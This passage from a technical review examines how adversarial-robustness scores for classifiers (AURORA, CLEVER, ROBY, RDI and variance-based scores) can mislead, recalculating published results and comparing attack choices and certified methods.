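Silva and colleagues list among the discount's required properties that it can't raise a rate. Yet the rate for the constrained Boundary Attack goes from 9.4% to 10.2%, so one of these entries must be wrong. Their breakdown of the same attack by class shows 94 changed labels out of 1,000, so 9.4% is right. The error doesn't affect the rounded scores.

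The misclassification rate also counts errors that are not evasions. Of the 94 changed labels, 59 belonged to attacks that now passed as benign, 21 to attacks that the classifier now mistook for a different type of attack, and 14 to benign connections that now raised an alarm. An intruder gains little from the last two kinds of error, but each one lowers the score as much as an evasion does.

The constrained samples may also be unrealistic. The median distances of 2 and 4 suggest that a typical successful sample changed at least one of the two categories, protocol or connection state, and that under HopSkipJump it changed both. An intruder guessing passwords over TCP can't simply switch to UDP. (Hartl and colleagues allowed changes only to packet length and timing.) The repair checks each category separately, so a UDP connection that ends in a TCP reset would pass. Silva and colleagues list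 dependencies between features as future work.

However, the repair makes the attacks look weaker than they could be. It cuts the untargeted Boundary Attack from 68.8% to 9.4%, because moving a sample to the nearest valid values often undoes the evasion. An attack that searched only among valid samples would need no repair, so it would avoid this loss. Silva and colleagues propose building such attacks, and A2PM's 89.2% suggests how many evasions the repaired attacks missed.

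### Recalculating the four scores

The paper doesn't spell out which rows each average covers. The published scores all follow if the misclassification rate covers only the untargeted versions, the success rate covers only the targeted ones, the accuracy loss covers both, and ZOO counts as zero:

| | $\text{MR}_{\text{adj}}$ | $\text{ASR}_{\text{adj}}$ | AD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained attacks and A2PM, average | 35.6 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 65 |
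| Constrained attacks and A2PM, worst case | 89.2 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 13 |
| Original attacks, average | 0.07 | 0.09 | 49.4 | 83 |
| Original attacks, worst case | 0.12 | 0.14 | 81.1 | 73 |

The same rule reproduces all four scores in the thesis, so it is probably how the tool works.

The same classifier is thus "not robust" with a score of 13 and "robust" with a score of 73. Almost all of the 27 points it loses in the last row come from the accuracy loss. AURORA doesn't discount this loss because it depends on both clean and altered data, and Silva and colleagues think a discount would blur the two. The last score would have been 99.9 if they had discounted the accuracy loss by the same factor, and 12 if they had discounted nothing.

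The undiscounted 12 is very close to the 13 from the constrained attacks, so in the worst case the impossible samples did not exaggerate the classifier's weakness. Discounting them made the result much less accurate.

A discounted success counts exactly like a failed attack in the score, even though an impossible sample that fools a classifier is no evidence of whether the classifier resists possible ones. If every attack goes far beyond the threshold, the first two terms are close to zero and the third can't exceed 100, so no classifier can score below about 67. An evaluator who uses only unsuitable attacks will therefore find every classifier "robust", including one that gets every attacked input wrong. It would be better to give no score when no attack has produced plausible samples.

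Silva and colleagues warn readers not to treat the scores from the original attacks as an absolute rating, and present them as an example of how a user can misjudge a classifier by testing it wrongly. The warning is fair, but it is in the paper, while the tool labels the score "robust", so someone who uses the tool without reading the paper may not see it.

### A ranking that depended on scaling

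The threshold can also change which of two classifiers looks stronger. In the thesis, Silva tested a CatBoost classifier and a small neural network on 100 connections each, with more features than in the later test. CatBoost's threshold was 1,277,308 because it received raw values, some of them very large, while the network received scaled values and had a threshold of 12.08.

The original HopSkipJump changed 76% of CatBoost's labels at a distance of 802 and all of the network's labels at a distance of 460. CatBoost's distance was far below its threshold, so the 76% counted in full, even though the samples broke the rules for categories. The network's distance was far above its threshold, so its 100% was reduced to 0.14%. CatBoost scored 88 on average and 48 in the worst case, compared with 93 and 61 for the network. Silva concluded that CatBoost, the better-performing model, was less robust.

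If AURORA had also discounted the original attacks on CatBoost to almost nothing, CatBoost would have scored about 95 and 72, both higher than the network's scores. The ranking came from how the data was scaled. Silva does say that the adjustment depends heavily on the threshold. The 2026 version removes this fault by scaling numerical features before measuring distances.

Another problem is that the threshold depends on where zero lies, because the allowance for a numerical feature is the size of its median. The relative distance in DeepFool has the same problem. A feature that is usually zero, such as a count of failed logins, adds nothing to the threshold, however much it varies between ordinary connections. In the 2026 test, the two categorical features contributed 4 to the threshold and the two numerical features together contributed about 0.03. A sample that changed both categorical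 features could therefore change almost nothing else without exceeding the threshold.

### Averages and worst cases

ZOO never changed a label, probably because a tree ensemble has no useful gradient for it to estimate. The thesis suggests instead that ZOO needed more queries than it had. In either case, the failure shows that ZOO was the wrong tool and reveals little about the classifier, but the standard score counts it as a quarter of the evidence.

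Without ZOO, the standard score for the constrained attacks falls from 65 to 53, and the classifier drops from "robust" to "moderately robust". (Averaging the misclassification rate over the targeted versions as well gives 66 and 54.) With five useless attacks instead of one, the score would be 83, or "very robust", so a developer could improve the rating by adding attacks that don't work.

For security, the worst case across attacks is a more useful score than the average, because an intruder who tries several methods will keep the one that works. Adding ineffective attacks to the toolbox also can't improve a worst-case score. An average would make sense if attackers chose methods in the same proportions as the toolbox. Some attackers do use crude methods, but nothing suggests that one in four would choose ZOO.

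However, the worst-case score depends on the strongest attack in the set. Without A2PM, the same classifier would score 82 on average and 55.5 in the worst case, instead of 65 and 13. A2PM was also by far the fastest attack. It changed 892 labels in 0.17 seconds, while the constrained Boundary Attack took 422 seconds to change 94. AURORA reports these times but doesn't use them in the score.

AURORA's worst case also understates what an attacker could achieve, because it chooses one attack for the whole dataset. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing success on each example separately. If one attack succeeds on half of the inputs and another on the other half, the worst-case rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every input succeeds every time. There is a sign of this in the test, where the targeted Boundary Attack changed 10.9% of labels and the untargeted one only 9.4%, although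 every change the targeted version finds would also count as an untargeted success. AURORA requires each attack to keep the inputs in their original order, so it could easily count an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests over 200 tabular models from finance, healthcare and security with a single combination of gradient and search attacks. It uses this combination because earlier work had found it the most effective against a tabular model. Since the score is not an average over several attacks, a model cannot raise it by resisting weak ones.

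Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting distance instead of success rate for attacks with no limit on perturbation size. Two such attacks, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, start from an input that already has the wrong label, so a success rate of 100% is unsurprising and the useful measure is how close they get to the original. AURORA's discount accounts for distance only beyond the threshold, so a classifier that fails at a distance of 0.1 gets the same score as one that fails at 4.

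### Variance across attacks

An older proposal uses the spread of the success rates instead of their average or maximum. Chang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of AI Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested six common image classifiers with 13 types of attack. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, the score is based on the variance of the 13 success rates:

$$V=\frac{1}{13}\sum_{i=1}^{13}(s_i-\bar s)^2,$$

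where $s_i$ is the success rate of attack $i$ and $\bar s$ is their mean.

The variance in success rate across attacks is zero whether they all succeed on 5% of inputs or all succeed on 95%. It measures only how much the rates differ, so it can't distinguish a classifier that resists all the attacks from one that is vulnerable to all of them.

The problem remains when the rates are unequal. Replacing every success rate $s_i$ with $1-s_i$ leaves the variance unchanged, because each rate stays at the same distance from the mean. A classifier that always withstands 12 attacks and always falls to the thirteenth has a variance of 0.071, and so does one that always falls to 12 attacks and always withstands the thirteenth. The two classifiers therefore get the same rating, whether a user treats low variance as good or bad.

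If Lee and colleagues' description is complete, this is a fatal flaw. In their abstract, Chang and colleagues don't mention the case of equal success rates, or a mean to go with the variance. They call the calculation "unbiased" and the algorithm "attack-agnostic". "Attack-agnostic" may mean that a user can put in any attacks, but the result still depends on which ones they choose.

Variance is useful alongside an average. In AURORA's constrained test, the four untargeted attacks changed between 0% and 89.2% of the labels. The mean was 35%, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was also 35 percentage points. A reader who sees both numbers can tell that the mean describes none of the attacks well.

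*CANARY*, an evaluation platform for image classifiers, has at least 30 attacks, half white-box and half black-box. It combines their results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each exam question and the ability of each candidate together. A question that every candidate answers correctly doesn't help to rank them, and similarly an attack that fails against every classifier shouldn't affect their order. Nobody would then have to decide whether to leave out attacks like ZOO. But the method needs results from many classifiers, and the developer of a single intrusion detector has results from only one.

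## Can a score be trusted if it depends on the attack used?

Bastani and colleagues fooled the digit-reading network LeNet on 715 of 10,000 test images with their own attack, on 132 with an older attack, and on only one with the fast gradient sign method. An evaluator who used only the fast gradient sign method would have concluded that almost nothing could fool this network.

An attack finds only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, whether the score is adversarial accuracy or ARS. The size of this inflation varies between classifiers, so it can also change their ranking.

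### Retraining against one attack

Bastani and colleagues showed this by retraining LeNet for two rounds on adversarial samples from the older attack, and separately for two rounds on samples from their own. They then measured how often each attack could fool each network:

| Network | Fooled by the older attack | Fooled by the newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the older attack's samples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
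| Retrained on the newer attack's samples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Retraining the network on samples from the older attack removed a quarter of its failures as measured by that attack, but only 18 of 715 as measured by the newer one. The ranking of the two retrained networks also reverses depending on which attack is used to measure them. Bastani and colleagues call this overfitting, since the network had learned to resist one method of finding adversarial samples but was otherwise about as easy to fool as before.

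The paper's own result may also depend on the attack used. The failure rate fell from 7.15% to 5.03%, a drop of 30%, when measured with the attack that supplied the training samples. When measured with the older attack, which played no part in that network's training, it fell by only 15%. So the improvement is probably real but smaller than 30%. The retraining experiments on ARS and SARS did not include a similar check with a second attack.

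### Is any attack the best everywhere?

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested this by splitting eight known attacks into parts and recombining them. Four loss functions, three ways of weighting the features, three norms, four rules for taking a step and two optional parts give $4\times3\times3\times4\times2\times2=576$ combinations, 568 of them new. They ran these against ordinary and adversarially trained networks on seven datasets: one of phishing pages, two of network traffic, one of malware and three of images.

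They also charged the attacker for computing time. The budget that an attack uses is

$$B=\text{distance}+\theta\times\text{time},$$

where $\theta$ ran from 0, the usual assumption that computing is free, to 2. Adding seconds to a distance requires an exchange rate between them, so a given value of $\theta$ means something only for one machine and one scaling of the features.

Sheatsley and colleagues compared each real attack with a theoretical one, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget takes the result of whichever attack lowers accuracy the most. They scored each real attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the theoretical attack's curve. An attack that was best at every budget would have an area of zero, but none of the 576 did. The theoretical attack uses one attack for the whole test set at each budget, so an attacker who picked the best attack for each input,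 as in AURORA's worst-case score, could lower accuracy further, even though Sheatsley and colleagues describe it as a limit on what any of the attacks could achieve.

On MNIST digits, they compared the budgets, on a normalised scale, that attacks needed to push accuracy below 1%:

| Norm | Best of 192 attacks | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| $L_2$ | 0.12 | 0.24 (Carlini and Wagner) |
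| $L_\infty$ | 0.22 | 0.24 (a variant of PGD) |

An evaluator who relied on the Carlini and Wagner attack would have reported twice the necessary $L_2$ distance. Ordinary PGD needed an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.29, about a third more than the best attack, and ranked 49th. DeepFool never got accuracy below 1%, so this comparison counts it as a failure, even though accuracy fell sharply at almost no distance. Sheatsley and colleagues found this puzzling and concluded that a single accuracy target is a crude way to rank attacks.

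The most important finding for robustness scores is that the best attacks on an undefended network tended to rank low on a defended one. The ten best $L_2$ attacks on the ordinary MNIST network, with computing time ignored, had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Testing the defended network with attacks chosen for their success on the undefended one would have made the defence look better than it was. Rankings didn't carry over well between kinds of data either. Under $L_\infty$, the attacks that did well on one network-traffic dataset also did well on the other, but the CIFAR-10 ranking resembled no other dataset's.

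AutoAttack, a widely used package, reduces the risk of choosing a poor attack by running four different attacks that need almost no tuning. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that a fixed set can still miss a weakness that an expert would find with an attack designed for that defence. They add that a later extension, Adaptive AutoAttack, automatically searches for a suitable combination of attacks.

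The choice of attack still matters with newer attacks, as the comparison of σ-zero with its rivals showed. A sensible evaluation therefore uses several strong attacks of different kinds, includes one adapted to the defence, and keeps the smallest successful change for each input. It should also give the attacks equal computing budgets, in line with the 2025 warning in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. These steps tighten the upper bound on the smallest change needed to evade the classifier, but a stronger attack might still lower it.

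### CLEVER: estimating the steepest slope

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a score computed without running an attack. It estimates a distance from the original input $x_0$ within which no adversarial sample exists. The estimate uses the margin $g(x)$, which is the classifier's output for its chosen label minus its output for a rival label. The label changes when the margin reaches zero, so if the margin never falls by more than $L$ per unit of distance, an attacker must move at least $g(x_0)/L$ from $x_0$ to change it.

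For detectors A and B from the first section, this can be done by hand. Both score the malicious input 10.5 against a threshold of 5, so both have a margin of 5.5. In $L_2$, the slope is the length of the list of weights:

$$L_A=\sqrt{6^2+9\times0.5^2}\approx6.18,\qquad L_B=\sqrt{10\times1.05^2}\approx3.32.$$

Dividing 5.5 by these gives 0.89 and 1.66, the same minimal perturbations found earlier. The results match because a weighted sum has the same slope everywhere.

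A neural network's slope varies from point to point, so the calculation needs the steepest slope anywhere within a radius $R$ of the input:

$$L=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le R}\|\nabla g(x)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,\qquad \text{CLEVER}=\min\Big(\frac{g(x_0)}{\hat L},\,R\Big).$$

Under the condition on $p$ and $q$, $L_2$ distances are paired with $L_2$ slopes, and $L_\infty$ distances with $L_1$ slopes. To get the estimate $\hat L$, Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points, calculate the slope at each point, and keep the steepest in each batch. They then fit the 500 maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme value theory that has an upper end point, and use that end point as $\hat L$. This takes 512,000 gradient calculations for one image and one rival label, about 25 times as many as adversarial sparsity needs per image. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*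 (2026), a systematic review, still presents this procedure as a way to measure robustness independently of any attack.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores of 11 networks with the distances that attacks needed. On most images the score was smaller than the distance, as a lower bound should be. Among the three networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the score exceeded the Carlini and Wagner attack's $L_2$ distance on at most 4% of images for two networks, and on 15 to 25% for the third, Inception-v3, depending on the rival label.

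Each of those cases is an error, since an attack had already succeeded at a distance that was safe according to the score. Errors also appear in the averages. Weng and colleagues report 33 average $L_2$ scores (11 networks with three choices of rival label), and five of them are larger than the average distance at which the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on the same images. The largest excess is for an MNIST network with bounded activations, a defence that caps the output of each unit. Its average score against the least likely label was 3.31, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.35.

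The defence also shows how such errors can mislead a developer:

| Rival label | Attack distance, without and with caps | CLEVER, without and with caps |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 2.38 → 2.35 | 1.26 → 3.31 |
| Random | 2.01 → 1.92 | 1.23 → 2.57 |
| Second choice | 1.50 → 1.40 | 0.99 → 1.58 |

Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that the caps had made the network more resilient. But the attack found slightly closer adversarial samples than it had before the caps were added, and all three scores for the capped network are too high to be valid lower bounds. The scores may be too high because a capped unit has a slope of zero once it reaches its cap, so random points could fall mostly on flat stretches and miss the steep ones.

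### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives an extreme example of this problem. Any fragile network can be modified to round each pixel to one of 255 levels before processing the image. The rounding hardly affects the images, and an attacker can still fool the network by moving pixels a few levels up or down. But a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the slope is zero at practically every random point. The estimate of $L$ is therefore also zero, and CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score.

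CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which the theory allows, and notes that the ramps can be made narrow enough for random points to miss them. But with 512,000 points and 3,072 values per image, there are about 1.6 billion chances to land on a ramp, and a ramp narrow enough for all of them to miss would be too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. This doesn't answer Goodfellow's other objection, which is that computers round every number, so no program satisfies the theory's conditions exactly, and a user gets no warning when rounding has spoiled the estimate.

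Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that developers are meant to use the score on their own networks. A developer knows about the rounding step and can calculate the slope as if it weren't there, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Weng and Zhang's team tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs and a large network, DenseNet, with two such steps (coarser colours and JPEG compression). The scores fell by 19 to 28%, so neither step falsely raised the network's score.

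Weng and colleagues conclude that this removes Goodfellow's concern. It does so only for rounding that the developer knows about, which Goodfellow had already conceded, and not for flat stretches that arise inside a network during training, where nobody knows to look for them. Weng and colleagues argue that random sampling will probably escape such regions, but the capped network in their own earlier tables suggests that it doesn't always. A high CLEVER score is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own, and an attack that succeeds at a shorter distance shows that the score is too high.

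The same reply introduces a second version of the score, which also uses the curvature of the margin. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages, 0.057 and 0.051 against the least likely label, while the attack needed 0.310. Even if both estimates were valid, the true average minimal perturbation could be anywhere from 0.057 to 0.310, a more than fivefold range.

### ROBY and RDI: how well are the classes separated?

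Two scores take less computation and need neither attacks nor slopes. Both use the output of the network's feature layer, a short list of numbers that the network computes for each input just before choosing a label. The reasoning is that if inputs with the same label lie close together in this layer and inputs with different labels lie far apart, an attacker must alter an input a lot to change its label.

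Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, calculate the centre of each class, the average distance $s_k$ of its members from that centre, and the distance $D_{kl}$ between the centres of classes $k$ and $l$. For each pair,

$$\text{ROBY}_{kl}=s_k+s_l-D_{kl},$$

and the score is the average over all pairs, after rescaling. Lower is better. (One printed formula has 1 minus the spread where the algorithm has the spread itself. Only the algorithm fits the stated meaning.)

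Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, object to the rescaling, which stretches each network's values to run from 0 to 1 separately and so makes different networks hard to compare. Their own score uses the average distance of inputs from their class centre, $\text{IntraD}$, and the average distance of the class centres from the centre of them all, $\text{InterD}$:

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{\text{InterD}-\text{IntraD}}{\max(\text{InterD},\text{IntraD})}.$$

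If the two distances are 5 and 2, RDI is $(5-2)/5=0.6$. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1.

Chen and colleagues tested ROBY on ten networks for each of three image datasets and report correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with PGD's success rate. Their table is even more impressive than that, because ROBY puts the ten networks in exactly the same order as the success rate on all three datasets. It does so even for three CIFAR-10 networks with success rates of 54.97%, 55.04% and 55.08%. Agreement this exact is surprising for a rough indicator, and it didn't last. Song and colleagues print both scores and the average attack success rate for 36 networks, from which one can calculate how well the orders agree. In this table, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

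| Dataset | ROBY | RDI |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.37 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | −0.20 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.09 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.75 | 1 |
| Speech commands | −0.60 | 1 |

ROBY was perfect in the paper that introduced it, but it does no better than chance overall in the paper that introduces RDI, where RDI is perfect. Song and colleagues used different attacks and may have implemented ROBY differently. It would still be wise to wait for a third group to test RDI.

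The attacks used as the benchmark also look weak. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Square Attack, which uses only a network's outputs, beat PGD, which has full access to the network, on all 18 networks under the same perturbation limit. PGD must therefore have missed adversarial samples. On CIFAR-10, this is because its ten steps of 0.0025 can move a pixel at most 0.025 from its starting point, while the limit was 0.1. RDI therefore matches the results of these particular attacks, which don't necessarily reflect how robust the networks are.

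The success rate seems to count images that the network misclassified before the attack, which ties it to ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy alone ranks the six networks in the same order as RDI.

A more basic objection to both scores is that they measure distances after the network has processed the input, while an attacker has to change the input itself. For example, if we treat each detector's score as the feature layer, the malicious input lies at 10.5 and the benign one at 0 for both detectors A and B. There is no spread within either class, so both get an RDI of 1, but A fails after one deletion and B after six. The positions of unaltered inputs don't show how far each change moves them, which the slope in CLEVER is meant to measure.

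Results for adversarially trained networks fit this objection. Among Chen and colleagues' 30 networks, adversarial training improved ROBY by a median of only 0.02, while the scores of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. If ROBY were accurate, architecture would matter far more than the best-known defence. Song and colleagues found that adversarial training raised RDI for almost all networks, which is a better result but shows only that the score moves in the right direction.

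The main attraction of these scores is speed. RDI took an average of 4.4 seconds per network, compared with 133 for PGD. But an evaluator could also attack a thirtieth of the images with PGD in about the same time as RDI takes. For a test set of 10,000, that is about 330 images, enough to estimate a success rate with a standard error below three percentage points.

### What counts as a proof?

Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A certified method instead proves that no change of a stated kind can alter the label. Detector B's weights are all equal, so deleting any five features leaves a score of 5.25, which is still above the threshold. This proof covers all 637 ways to delete one to five of the ten features, without testing any of them.

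Random tests can't do the same, however many of them a classifier passes. Detector C, from the section on search effort, has 100 features and fails only when two particular ones change. An evaluator who tried 1,000 different random pairs would have an 80% chance of missing that pair and might call C robust to two changes. Checking all 4,950 pairs would find it, but checking every combination of up to five changes would take about 79 million tests.

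Verification methods avoid this by using the classifier's structure. The solver that Kantchelian and colleagues applied to tree ensembles rules out whole groups of inputs at once, and Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles whose structure makes the check fast. Neural networks are harder to verify. Weng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verifying one input to a network with a few hundred neurons took a few hours.

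Randomised smoothing, which Song and colleagues list among the certified methods, also uses random noise. The classifier labels many noisy copies of each input and returns the majority label. A theorem then gives a distance, based on the size of the majority, within which no perturbation can change that label, with a small stated chance of error. Testing an ordinary classifier on noisy inputs provides no such guarantee, even if its labels stay the same.

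When a proof attempt fails, the classifier may still be robust on that input. If a method certifies 60% of inputs and the best attack leaves 72% correctly labelled, the true share of robust inputs lies between those two figures. Reporting both shows how many inputs remain undecided.

A guarantee also applies only to the kind of change it specifies. The hardened tree ensemble in the 2015 study was weak under the other three distances, and a guarantee about the number of changed pixels would not have shown this.

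### Which samples does the comparison cover?

Comparing two classifiers' scores can be misleading even if the attack is perfect. Evaluators usually attack only the samples that a classifier originally got right, and these differ between classifiers. Suppose a test set contains 50 obvious malicious files and 50 subtle ones. If detector G catches all 100 and detector H catches only the obvious ones, G's score covers all 100 files, while H's covers only the 50 obvious ones.

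| | Detector G | Detector H |
|---|---|---|
| Files detected before the attack | 100 | 50 |
| Obvious files that then evade detection | 5 | 10 |
| Subtle files that then evade detection | 40 | none left to attack |
| Attack success rate on its own detected files | 45% | 20% |
| Attack success rate on files both detect | 10% | 20% |
| Malicious files still caught | 55 | 40 |

G is harder to evade than H on the 50 files that both detect. H looks more than twice as robust by the usual success rate because it missed the difficult files before the attack began.

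Comparing detectors on a common set removes the unfair advantage. Allagan and colleagues did this with their phishing pages, and Kantchelian and colleagues with their images. But the common set contains only the easier cases. It leaves out the 40 subtle files that G lost, and adding one poor detector shrinks the set for all the others. An evaluator should therefore also report how many of all the malicious files each detector still catches after the attack, as in the last row.

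### Changed features and working files

All the attacks in Sheatsley and colleagues' study change lists of numbers, which for images, but not for malware, is nearly the same as changing the thing itself. Their malware dataset describes each program by 58 features taken from the computer's memory while the program runs, and an attack that alters these numbers doesn't show that anyone could write a program to produce them. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a realistic sample has to keep its original function and survive whatever preprocessing the detector applies.

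A score based on feature changes is too pessimistic if the successful changes correspond to no working file, and too optimistic if a single edit to a file can alter more features than the evaluator's limit allows. Zhang and colleagues' PDF test let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, which is closer to what an attacker can do to a real file than changing every keyword count freely. But an edit that added 80 keywords at once would exceed the test's limit of 50, even if it took the attacker no more work than adding one.

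Suppose a feature attack evades a PDF detector on 60 of 100 malicious files. The evaluator then tries to build each altered file, checks in an isolated environment that it still behaves as before, extracts its features again and reruns the detector. If only 28 files pass these checks and still evade the detector, the attack's realistic success rate is 28%. An attack that edits the files directly might succeed on 45, including some on which the feature attack failed. Neither 60% nor 28% would then be a safe estimate of what an attacker can do.

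A detector retrained on altered feature lists as a defence may resist those lists and little else, much as LeNet learned to resist the older attack's samples. To find out, the evaluator has to test the retrained detector on working files from a method that supplied none of the training samples.
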